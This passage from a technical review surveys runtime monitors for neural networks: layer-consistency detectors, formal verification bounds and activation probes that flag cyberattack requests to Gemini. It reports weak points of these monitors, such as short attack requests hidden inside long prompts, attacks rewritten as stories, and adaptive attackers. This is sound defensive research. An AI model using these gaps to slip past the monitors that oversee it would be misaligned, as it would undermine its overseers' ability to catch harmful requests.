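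The choice of one-class model also made a large difference. On a digit network, NIC's support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries around separate clusters, caught every attack. A nearest-neighbour model in its place caught between 1% and 26%, depending on the attack.

NIC slowed small networks by less than 10% and ImageNet networks by 18 to 28%. The detection rates come from 100 deliberately altered inputs for each attack and network, and the attacker in these tests did not know about the monitor. A hardware fault large enough to change a layer's verdict should also produce an unusual pair, but the paper reports no test of this.

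### Tracing the path to the answer

Another way to examine the relation between layers is to trace which connections produced the answer. In *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, Qiu, Leng and colleagues call these connections the effective path and liken them to the sequence of instructions a program executes.

The method starts at the neuron for the predicted class and works backwards. At each neuron on the path, it selects the smallest set of incoming connections that together supply at least half of the neuron's value. It then adds the neurons at the other end of those connections to the path and repeats the step for them until it reaches the input.

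In the small network from the first section, the input (2, 1) leads to the activations (1, 5) and a first output of 1 + 5 = 6. The second neuron contributes 5 of the 6, so the path to the first output goes through that neuron alone. The neuron's value is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, and the first input number contributes 4 of it, so the path starts at that input.

The input (2, −3) produces the activations (5, 1), and the first output is again 6. This time the first neuron contributes 5 of the 6, and the second input number contributes 3 of that neuron's 5. Both inputs activate the same neurons and give the winning output the same score, but their paths share no connections.

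The program establishes what is normal for a class by merging the paths of all its correctly classified training images. At runtime, it calculates for each layer what share of the new input's path lies within the merged path of the predicted class. If every training input of the class had followed the first path above, the input (2, −3) would score zero. On a small network that classifies digits, unaltered test images nearly always scored 1, while most altered ones scored lower.

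The detector also traces a path for the class that came second. An attack often pushes the true class into second place, so its path looks more normal than a second-place path usually does. The final score is a weighted sum of the layer scores for the first class minus a weighted sum for the second, and the detector raises an alarm when this score is low.

Qiu and colleagues report that the method beat an earlier path-based detector on six kinds of attack, with up to 500 times less overhead. Unlike NIC, it needs examples of attacks to set its weights, although they say it also works on kinds of attack it wasn't trained on. Merging the paths of many images into one class path creates the same difficulty as a box, because a new path can consist entirely of familiar connections that no single training image combined.

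### Comparing the layers with the final answer

Networks also misclassify unaltered inputs, often with high confidence. In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier that gave its chosen class a probability above 70% in three quarters of its wrong answers. Their monitor, SelfChecker, builds on an earlier finding that a network can reach the right class in a middle layer but still output the wrong one. In one of their examples, a network classified a handwritten 6 as a 1, although two of its three convolutional layers implied a 6.

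SelfChecker finds the class that a layer implies by comparing the layer's activations with those from training. For each layer and class, it estimates how densely the training activations fill the space around a point x:

f(x) = (1/mh) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

Here x₁ to xₘ are the training activations, K is a bell-shaped curve, and h sets its width. The formula centers a copy of K on every training point and adds up the copies' heights at x. The layer implies whichever class has the highest density at x. If most of the selected layers imply a class other than the network's answer, SelfChecker prepares an alarm. It then estimates which class is right and cancels the alarm if that class matches the network's answer.

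SelfChecker selects different layers for each class. It tries every combination of layers on a separate set of validation images and keeps the best. A network with 20 layers has about a million combinations. For a network trained on pictures of clothing, SelfChecker detected 51% of the errors using the selected layers and 33% using all layers, though using all layers raised fewer false alarms (2.5% instead of 3.5%).

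Like NIC, Dissector, a 2020 monitor, trains extra classifiers on the inner layers. It uses their probabilities to judge how well the layers support the final answer. Xiao and colleagues compared Dissector with SelfChecker and with ConfidNet, a second network that estimates confidence from the features near the output. The figures below are averages over ten combinations of image dataset and network. The false-positive rates for Dissector and ConfidNet, and ConfidNet's delay, are averages of the separate results in the paper.

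| Monitor | Detection rate (wrong answers) | False-positive rate | Delay per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 60.56% | 2.04% | 35 ms |
| Dissector | 60.13% | 7.7% | 50 ms |
| ConfidNet | 54.30% | 4.0% | 1 ms |

SelfChecker is the most accurate method here, but ConfidNet comes fairly close in about a thirtieth of the time and doesn't examine the layers separately. SelfChecker's detection rate ranged from 42% on a clothing dataset to 84% on one with 100 classes.

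Some of the errors SelfChecker misses may be due to its design, since it compares each layer with the final answer rather than with the layer before it. If a network goes wrong early and the later layers build on the mistake, most layers will support the wrong answer and SelfChecker will not raise an alarm. NIC checks pairs of consecutive layers, so it could still detect the abnormal transition where the mistake began.

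The same paper reports that in simulated driving, SelfChecker caught 201 of 203 steering anomalies in one network. But the paper's other figures imply about 400 false alarms, so only about a third of the alarms were correct. The delay rose to between 63 and 68 milliseconds because the monitor had to analyse 32 video frames at a time. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this is too slow for real-time driving.

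A later version, SelfChecker++, also looks for altered inputs. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues report in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment* that it detected 70.09% of them on average. It caught 63.10% of wrong answers on ordinary test images, slightly more than the original, but its false-positive rate was 5.77%, nearly three times as high. The newer average covers two more combinations of network and image collection, which may account for part of the increase.

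### An attempt to repeat the results

SelfChecker's figures came from its own developers. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce them, along with DeepInfer's, and added a third tool, Prophecy, which two of the team had helped create.

DeepInfer starts with a range in which the output should lie and works backwards through the layers to derive conditions on the input, using a technique that Edsger Dijkstra developed for ordinary programs. Suppose the first output of the small network, which is the sum of the first layer's activations, a + b, must be at least 3. While both neurons are active, a + b equals three times the first input number, so that number must be at least 1. At runtime, DeepInfer counts how many such conditions the new input violates and compares the counts with thresholds from validation data, so it needs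 no record of the layers' activations.

Prophecy runs labelled data through the network and trains a decision tree for each layer to predict, from the neurons' values, whether the final answer is right. The verdict is the majority prediction across layers, or "uncertain" if there is a tie.

SelfChecker passed the first test on the only network for which its developers had published the files, a classifier of small colour images. The repeated run detected 64.0% of the errors with a false-positive rate of 3.0%, compared with 61.9% and 2.0% in the original. The results for the other nine combinations remain unconfirmed.

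The team could only partly reproduce DeepInfer's results. Its developers published 29 networks that read rows of data instead of images. The numbers matched for all eight networks that dealt with diabetes or house prices, but not for the 21 that dealt with bank customers or credit risk. For the bank networks, even the number of mistakes the networks made was different. The team found that one published script lacked part of the code and that others loaded precomputed values from a file. They also could not reliably reproduce a second table of results in DeepInfer's paper, which appeared to swap the counts of right and wrong predictions. Two network files had also been swapped between folders.

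On one diabetes network, DeepInfer accepted all 153 predictions, which reproduced its developers' reported result, but 54 of those predictions were wrong. When the team ran DeepInfer on a credit network, it rejected 89 of 200 predictions, although the network had made only two mistakes.

DeepInfer stopped with an error when it received images, and SelfChecker's density estimate failed on tabular data. The team changed DeepInfer to start from an inner layer instead of the input, and adjusted SelfChecker's density calculation so it would run. Prophecy handled both kinds of data without changes.

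To compare the tools, Pinconschi and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts no better than chance:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the wrong answers that the monitor caught and missed, and FP and TN are the right answers that it rejected and accepted. In the repeated SelfChecker run, these were 1,251, 704, 239 and 7,806, which gives 0.68. The study reports these scores:

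| Tool | Rows of data, average | Images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInfer | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| SelfChecker | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Prophecy | 0.31 | 0.06 |

Prophecy may have scored low on images because the network made so few mistakes on its training data that the decision trees had little to learn from. With equal numbers of right and wrong examples, the score rose to 0.50.

Some of the monitors were useless, which the averages do not show. The modified SelfChecker rejected more than 70% of the correct answers from most of the bank networks, and rejected every answer from one of them. DeepInfer accepted every answer from three networks. The ranking is also doubtful, because the study's tables give different counts of the networks' mistakes. For the first bank network, the count is 202 in the description of the networks, 538 in SelfChecker's results, 648 in DeepInfer's and 232 in Prophecy's. A monitor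 does not change the network's answers, so all four counts should be the same if the test data were the same.

SelfChecker used by far the most resources. Preparing it for the image network took 32 minutes and about 40 gigabytes of memory, and checking the 10,000 test images took another 23 minutes, or 135 milliseconds per image. Its developers had measured 26 milliseconds for the same type of network, though on a different machine. DeepInfer and Prophecy each checked all the images in less than half a minute.

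A monitor's measured rates apply only to the networks and data on which its developers tested it. SelfChecker's original result held up, but even after the team repaired the method, it was nearly worthless on some of the bank data.

### Reading the layers as a sequence

NIC examines two layers at a time, and SelfChecker combines the layers' votes without regard to their order. A monitor could instead read all the layers in sequence and learn how activations normally develop from the input to the answer. Arunan J (2026) tried this in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, using a ResNet-50 that classifies small colour photographs with 94% accuracy.

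The monitor takes activations from five points in the main network and summarises each set in 112 numbers. Most of these describe how quickly the activations vary across the image, measured with Fourier and wavelet transforms, and the rest are statistics such as the mean and variance. A small recurrent network reads the five summaries one at a time, in both directions, and outputs the probability that the main network's answer is wrong. Its training examples included ordinary mistakes, rotated and noisy images, and adversarial inputs.

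The underlying hypothesis is that activations change more abruptly between layers when the network makes a mistake. Arunan J measures this change, called spectral drift, as the distance between the frequency patterns of neighbouring layers:

Dₖ = ‖F(Aₖ) − F(Aₖ₊₁)‖

Here Aₖ is the set of activations at point k, and F is the Fourier transform. The average drift was 6.99 for wrong answers and 6.86 for right ones. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, since the values in each group typically vary by about 1. If both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen wrong answer has more drift than a randomly chosen right one only about 54% of the time.

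The full monitor did much better on average, with an AUC of 79.0% across three training runs that differed only in their random starting point. But the individual runs scored 90.9%, 96.2% and 50.0%, and the last is no better than guessing. Arunan J acknowledges that the training is brittle. The monitor also did little better than chance on a smaller network, ResNet-18.

Other tests cast doubt on the explanation. When Arunan J removed the Fourier features, which the idea of spectral drift depends on, the first run's score rose from 90.9% to 95.8%. Replacing the recurrent network with one that averages the five summaries, ignoring their order, lowered the score only to 88.0%. Both changes are small compared with the gaps between the three runs, so the experiment offers little evidence that the order of the summaries matters.

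The comparison with other methods is also hard to trust. The network's own confidence scored 50.5%, and the Mahalanobis distance scored 32.7%, which would have been the best result of the seven alternatives if its verdicts had been reversed. These results suggest a fault in the test. The paper also takes the mistakes used to train the monitor and those used to test it from the same validation set and describes no split between them, so the monitor may have been trained on some of the test images.

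All these monitors were designed for networks that choose among a fixed set of classes or predict a number, and they would not be simple to adapt to language models. A NIC-style classifier would need a class for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, so a pair of layers would produce a vector of 200,000 numbers or more. The monitor would also need training examples of correct answers, but a sentence usually has several acceptable next words, and an error may become clear only many tokens later.

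## Proving bounds on layers in advance and checking them at runtime

NIC, SelfChecker and the box monitors learn what is normal from examples, so they cannot guarantee anything about the network's output on a new input. Researchers in formal methods, who prove properties of programs mathematically, argue that a network in an aircraft or a car needs such a guarantee. They want engineers to prove before deployment that every input in a set leads to an acceptable output. The monitor then only has to check at runtime whether each input is in that set.

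Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write such a property as

x ∈ D_in ⟹ f(x) ∈ D_out

where D_in is the set of inputs that the proof covers and D_out is the set of acceptable outputs. If D_in is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input number, the runtime test takes two comparisons per number, however large the network is. The difficult part is the proof.

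### Interval propagation

The simplest proof method carries a range for each neuron through the layers. If each activation aⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, the next layer's sum zᵢ is smallest when positive weights meet lower limits and negative weights meet upper limits:

lowest zᵢ = Σ (wᵢⱼ > 0) wᵢⱼ lⱼ + Σ (wᵢⱼ < 0) wᵢⱼ uⱼ + bᵢ

Swapping the limits gives the highest value. ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

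In the small network from the first section, the first layer's weights have rows (1, −1) and (2, 1), and the second layer's have rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Suppose the first input lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2:

| Step | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 |
| First layer, before ReLU | −1 to 3 | 2 to 8 |
| First layer, after ReLU | 0 to 3 | 2 to 8 |
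| Second layer, before ReLU | 2 to 11 | −1 to 8 |
| Output | 2 to 11 | 0 to 8 |
| True range of the output | 3 to 9 | 1 to 7 |

This proves that the first output is at least 2 for every input in the box. The network would also meet a requirement of at least 2.5, but interval propagation cannot prove that it does.

The ranges are too wide because the method treats the neurons as independent. The first output can reach 11 only if the first activation is 3, which requires x₂ = 0, and the second is 8, which requires x₂ = 2. When both neurons are active, x₂ cancels out of their sum, because (x₁ − x₂) + (2x₁ + x₂) = 3x₁. The same error recurs at each further layer, starting from ranges that are already too wide, so the bounds for a deep network can become useless.

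The proven ranges also serve as a crude check that the layer ran correctly. For an input in the box, a correct first layer never produces a second activation above 8, so a 9 means the computation went wrong. The check misses a fault that turns a 5 into a 7, because both values are within the range, but a checksum would catch it.

### Tighter bounds

A tighter method has to remember that several neurons depend on the same input. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe a verification tool that does this with star sets. A star set consists of a centre, a list of directions, and linear constraints on how far one may move in each direction. The input box in the example has its centre at (2, 1), so the first layer's sums before ReLU are

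(1, 5) + α(1, 2) + β(−1, 1), with α and β between −1 and 1

Here α and β are the distances of the two inputs from the centre. Adding the two sums cancels the β terms and gives 6 + 3α, which ranges from 3 to 9.

ReLU complicates this because the first sum can be negative. An exact method splits the set where the sum is zero, adds the split as a constraint, and computes the outputs of each piece separately. The first output ranges from 3 to 9 in the piece where the neuron is active and from 3 to 6 in the other, so its true range is 3 to 9. But each neuron whose sum can have either sign may double the number of pieces, so 20 such neurons can produce more than a million.

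Linear bounds are a cheaper compromise. They replace ReLU with two straight lines, one above it and one below. For a sum s between −1 and 3, ReLU(s) is at most 0.75(s + 1) and at least s. Substituting these lines into the first output gives

3x₁ ≤ output ≤ 2.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.75

which means a range of 3 to 9.5 for inputs in the box. The lower line could also have been zero, since ReLU is never negative, but the output's lower limit would then have been only 2. The choice of line therefore matters, and α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the last two annual competitions, optimises it numerically. If the bounds are still too loose, the tool splits the problem into cases, for example by assuming that one neuron is active and then that it is inactive, and bounds each case separately. This strategy is called branch and bound.

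### Why exact verification is hard

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Guy Katz and colleagues' classic 2017 proof shows that a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, another NP-complete problem. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z".

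With 1 for true and 0 for false, Manino and colleagues build the logical operations as follows:

- "not x" is 1 − x.
- "x or y or z" is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z), which is 0 only if all three are 0.
- "p and q" is ReLU(p + q − 1).

A network's inputs can also be fractions, so the encoding forces each one to be 0 or 1 by requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0. At x = 0.5, for instance, the left side is 0.5, so the requirement is not met. A verifier that can decide whether this network ever outputs 1 has solved the 3-SAT problem. Manino and colleagues found that the original version of this requirement fails because every number between 0 and 1 satisfies it, and they repaired the argument by replacing it.

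NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a verifier may still handle many practical networks quickly. Once it finds an input that violates the bound, anyone can easily confirm the violation by running the network on that input.

### What current verifiers can handle

The best evidence on practical networks comes from an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of 13 tools on rented servers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The tool must prove the property or find a counterexample, an input that violates it. These are some of the networks:

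| Network | Parameters | Input numbers | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 min on average |

In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple tool, which searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting into cases, solved 1,551. It found 1,007 counterexamples, almost as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, so case splitting seems to matter mainly for proofs.

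The high total is not evidence of success on large networks. Almost a third of the problems concerned the sentence classifier, and only 18 concerned VGG-16. Some of the VGG-16 properties allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers had two or three layers, far fewer than a language model, and their designers had replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify.

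The previous year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), lists the same winner among seven tools. In both years, the most successful approach combined linear bounds computed on a GPU with branch and bound. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems. Developers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, write it over two months.

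Verifiers also have bugs that can lead them to give wrong answers. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. In 2026, the organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, the previous year's runner-up, and one from α,β-CROWN. A runtime monitor that relied on a mistaken proof would go on accepting inputs that the network handles badly. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

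### Layers as steps of a transition system

Most verifiers encode the whole network as one problem. In September 2026, Kolárik and colleagues also tried proving one step at a time. In their encoding, the state of the system is the current layer's activations, and one transition formula describes how each layer's state leads to the next. A solver then searches for an inductive invariant, a statement about the activations x at layer ℓ that meets three conditions:

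1. Initiation: the statement is true of the starting input at layer 0.
2. Inductiveness: if the statement is true at one layer, it is true at the next.
3. Safety: if the statement is true at the last layer, the network gives the intended answer.

The small network has a simple invariant showing that the first output is at least 3. At layer 0, the input lies in the box. At layer 1, the two activations sum to between 3 and 9. At layer 2, the first output lies between 3 and 9. Each statement follows from the one before, and the last implies the requirement. The ranges from interval propagation are also inductive but are too loose to meet the third condition.

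An invariant could be useful at runtime because it describes the transitions between layers. If a layer's activations satisfy it, the proof guarantees the network's answer as long as the remaining layers run correctly. If the next layer's activations then violate it, the computation between the two layers must have gone wrong. Kolárik and colleagues wanted invariants that explain why a network assigned an input to a class, and they did not build a runtime monitor.

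Their solver guesses an invariant by filling the gaps in templates such as "at layer _, neuron i is at most _", then checks the conditions. They tested it on networks with one to eight hidden layers of 50 neurons each, which predict heart-attack risk from 13 inputs or obesity levels from 15. The solver mostly exceeded the five-minute limit per input, and timed out on all the image networks.

Fixing every neuron in the state it had for the starting input, active or inactive, made the search much faster. The solver no longer had to consider both cases at each ReLU, and it finished on networks where it had previously timed out. However, the proof then covers only inputs that produce the same pattern of active and inactive neurons. A runtime monitor could check for that pattern, but many ordinary inputs would fail the check.

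### Starting the proof at a hidden layer

In 2019, Divya Gopinath and colleagues used Prophecy, the decision-tree tool described in the previous section, to learn on-off patterns in hidden layers that seemed to imply a particular answer. They then used a verifier to try to prove each implication.

Another approach assumes that activations stay within the ranges recorded on training data and proves what follows. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, notes that earlier work used this reasoning to verify a highway driving system. Suppose two first-layer activations ranged from 0 to 3 and from 2 to 6 in training. Interval propagation through the second layer alone proves that its first output lies between 2 and 9 if the activations stay in those ranges. At runtime, a box monitor checks this assumption on every input.

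Starting the proof at an intermediate layer avoids reasoning about pixels, and the bounds are tighter because the proof covers fewer layers. But the earlier layers remain unproven. If they produce a car's activations for an image of a scooter, the monitor accepts those activations and the proof still holds, because it guarantees only that the later layers respond acceptably to the activations they receive.

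### Monitors with a proven tolerance

Propagated bounds can also reduce a box monitor's false alarms. When Cheng tried activation monitors on a laboratory race track, tiny changes in lighting produced values slightly outside the recorded ranges. The usual remedy is to enlarge the boxes by a percentage, but this does not guarantee that any particular change will no longer cause a false alarm.

Cheng's monitor instead calculates how far a small change can move the activations. The engineer chooses the maximum change, Δ, and the layer where it may occur, which can be the input. For each training example, the program lets every value at that layer vary by up to Δ and propagates the resulting intervals to the monitored layer. It records the intervals at the monitored layer instead of single points.

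For the training input (2, 1) with Δ = 0.5, the first component ranges from 1.5 to 2.5 and the second from 0.5 to 1.5. The first layer's activations range from 0 to 2 and from 3.5 to 6.5, so the monitor records this rectangle instead of the point (1, 5). An on-off monitor can use the same method, accepting either state for a neuron whose interval crosses the threshold.

The monitor is guaranteed not to raise an alarm if every value of a new input at the chosen layer is within Δ of the corresponding value of a single training example. An alarm therefore proves that no training example is that close. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes. If a camera moves slightly, for instance, the scene may look the same to a person even though many pixel values change by more than Δ.

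The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the check will detect unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers. An input far from every training example can still produce activations inside the recorded region, and the network's answer to an accepted input can be wrong. Loose intervals make this worse. The rectangle in the example includes (2, 6.5), which no change of up to 0.5 can produce, because 2 requires the second input to be 0.5 and 6.5 requires it to be 1.5.

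On the race track, a network converted camera images into points for a vehicle to follow. The new method reduced the monitor's false-positive rate from 0.62% to 0.125%, which at ten images a second is still one false alarm every 80 seconds on average. Cheng reports that the monitor detected darkness, ice and a construction site about as often as before, but gives no detection rates. Some other monitors in the experiment raised no false alarms but gave few warnings of any kind, so a low false-positive rate alone is weak evidence that a monitor works.

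### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Most verifiers model networks in exact real arithmetic, but networks run in floating point. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, an activation function defined as x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, a larger input always gives a larger output. In 32-bit floating point, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but 15.00000286 gives only 0.93749994. A proof in exact arithmetic that SoftSign never decreases therefore doesn't hold for the floating-point program. Manino and colleagues say that such discrepancies in whole networks are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that verifiers produce.

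One remedy is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 test problems in C with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, eight tools for verifying ordinary software gave the right verdict on 11% of the problems, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. About a fifth of the verdicts were therefore wrong, and the tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

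Even a successful proof of this kind would apply to only one program. The order of addition in a large model can vary with the GPU and batch size, so a proof for one order may not cover the next request.

The competition faces the same problem when a tool reports a counterexample very close to a limit. Since 2026, the organisers have run each reported input through one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only when they allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these cases may still depend on how the software rounds. The team behind PyRAT, one of the competing tools, claims that its bounds remain valid in floating point, but only when it runs on an ordinary processor.

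Engineers can also leave a margin for rounding error. If they need an output to be at least 2.9 and prove that it is at least 3, the guarantee holds for any rounding error below 0.1. They must then prove that the error stays below 0.1, but the research on checksums showed that the traditional bound on rounding error does not apply to wide layers in BF16.

Rounding can also affect the stored weights. NNV3 can treat each weight as a range and prove that an answer holds for every value in it. Tumlin and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier with five hidden layers, varying the weights of one layer by 0.2% of their range, about the rounding error of 8-bit storage. The tool proved that the classification was safe for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The other 31 may also be safe, but the bounds were too loose to prove it. The analysis does not yet cover rounding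 from calculating with 8-bit numbers on a chip.

### Running a verifier on each live input

Once the network has computed its output for a live input, that output needs no proof, because a monitor can compare it directly with the permitted range. A verifier adds information only about nearby inputs, such as the same scene with a little camera noise.

Interval propagation is fast enough to use at runtime, since it takes about twice the arithmetic of an ordinary run, but its bounds are often too loose. Stronger methods can take minutes. The competition report includes results for six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. Even on these, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% of 60,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

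One of these networks classified 83.5% of its test images correctly. The verifier could prove for only 66.0% of the images that the answer was correct and that no change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in each pixel value would alter it. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever this proof failed would reject 21% of the correct answers. On the other five networks, it would reject between 29% and 40%. Some of these alarms would be informative, because a tiny change could alter the answer. But a successful proof does not mean that an answer at runtime is right, since a network can misclassify an image and every slightly altered version of it in the same way.

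Tumlin and colleagues offer a statistical tool for cases where exact analysis is too slow. It runs the network on random samples from the input set and calculates output bounds that hold with a stated probability. This works for much larger networks, but the stated probability does not apply to inputs chosen by an attacker.

Doing the proofs in advance avoids the delay of doing them at runtime, but it rarely helps with images. A box that allows each pixel value to change by 1/255 covers less than 1% of that value's range. Even a 32×32 color image has 3,072 of these values, and a new photograph would almost never fall inside the box on all of them.

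The approach works much better for networks with few inputs. One set of competition problems involves controllers with two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The task is to prove a safety property for every state within fixed limits, such as a range of positions and speeds. If the proof succeeds, the runtime monitor needs at most 12 comparisons to confirm that the current state is within those limits.

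## Reading selected layers of language models for a named property

A proof in advance needs a set of inputs that engineers can describe with a few limits, such as a range of speeds. Nobody can describe dangerous requests to a chatbot that way, because a request for help breaking into a company's network can be worded in countless ways and may differ by only a few words from a security engineer's legitimate question.

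Developers of language models define a hazard by example. They collect prompts that contain it and prompts that do not, then train a probe to distinguish the two sets using activations from one or a few layers. If a middle layer already represents whether a request is an attack, the monitor can read that layer without checking the other transitions.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) argue for probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, drawing on their work at Google DeepMind. They say that training a model to refuse attacks is not reliable enough, and that having a second language model read every request could double the cost of the service. A probe adds very little to the cost because it uses activations the model has already computed.

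### A linear probe and its verdict

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. For a token with activations x₁ to x_D, the score and the probability of the hazard are

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_D x_D + b  and  p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

To train the probe, engineers run labelled prompts through the language model, record one layer's activations, and adjust w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. The language model's weights stay the same. At runtime, the monitor raises an alarm when p exceeds a threshold.

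A prompt has many tokens, so the probe has to combine their scores into one. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the probe's weights are 2 and −1, and b is −1. A prompt of three tokens with activations (1, 5), (4, 1) and (2, 3) gets the scores −4, 6 and 0. Their mean, 0.67, gives a probability of 66%. The maximum, 6, gives 99.8%, and the last token's score, 0, gives 50%. With a threshold of 90%, only the maximum triggers an alarm.

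An attention probe learns how much each token should count. It has one set of weights, v, for scoring a token and another, q, for its importance:

s = Σⱼ e^(q·xⱼ) (v·xⱼ) / Σⱼ e^(q·xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the list of activations for token j. If q is zero, every token counts equally and the formula gives the mean.

### The cost of reusing activations

Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, performs about 70 billion multiplications for each token. A linear probe on one of its layers adds 8,192, one for each activation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that probes use about a million times less compute than a separate language-model monitor. This reduction depends on the monitored model already running for another purpose, because otherwise its computation has to be counted too.

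The software also has to copy the activations out of the model. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured this step for one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. A single request took about 26 milliseconds to pass through the model, and copying added no measurable delay. Copying slowed a batch of eight requests by 0.067%. The copy took up 4 to 41 megabytes, depending on the length of the input. These figures exclude the probe's arithmetic and any work done in response to its alarms.

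### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Harmless prompts can look very similar, such as a student's question about how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 or a programmer's request for a review of insecure code. Their probes use a layer from the middle of the model and examine only the prompt, not the answer.

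The tests covered four kinds of harmless prompt and five kinds of attack. The team compared classifiers by a weighted average of their error rates. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms would affect many more people. A false alarm on a harmless security question counted less than a missed attack.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and an attacker can place a short request before, after or between whole code repositories. Averaging the token scores hides such a request. If 100 tokens score 8 and the other 900,000 score −1, the mean is still about −1.

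Training on long prompts would have helped, but it required 22 times the resources because the activations did not fit in the chips' memory. The team instead looked for designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. One design, MultiMax, scores each token in several ways and adds up the highest score from each. Another, the rolling attention probe, slides a ten-token window along the prompt, computes an attention-weighted average in each window, and keeps the highest average. The table compares these designs with older probes and with language models given written instructions for the same task.

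| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
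| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

Taking a maximum finds the hidden attacks but raises more false alarms, since any token in a million-token prompt could score high by chance. The rolling window reduces these false alarms because one odd token has less influence on an average of ten.

The team also used AlphaEvolve for the search. In this Google system, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. After about 2,500 attempts, it found a probe with an error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from that of the rolling attention probe. The new probe resembled MultiMax.

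### Are the probes better than language models?

The rolling attention probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work made more weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro and beat only Flash-Lite. These results do not support the first half of their claim of "better performance than language models at over 10,000× lower cost". Elsewhere in the paper they call the best probes "comparable" to Flash and Pro, which is fairer given the wide error bars. The cost advantage is plausible because the probe reuses activations.

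The selected probe missed fewer of the attacks disguised with known tricks than Flash did (2.4% versus 8.7%), but more of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories (42.5% versus 20.7%).

The probe and the language model make different mistakes, so combining them can work better than using either alone. In a cascade, the probe decides the clear cases and a prompt is forwarded to the language model only if the probe's score lies between two thresholds. Forwarding about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, although the confidence intervals overlap. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a cascade can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The cost is presumably this low because the forwarded prompts are shorter than average.

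Google used these findings when it added probes to the Gemini models that the public uses. The harmless test prompts include samples of real traffic, but experts or language models wrote the attacks, so the results don't measure how many real attackers the deployed probes stop. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor. They did not compare their single-layer probes with Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, which they describe as using activations from every layer.

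### High-stakes conversations

Averaging works much better when the hazard depends on the whole text. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, such as those about medical treatment or investments, in which the model's answer could have serious consequences. They chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B based on early tests.

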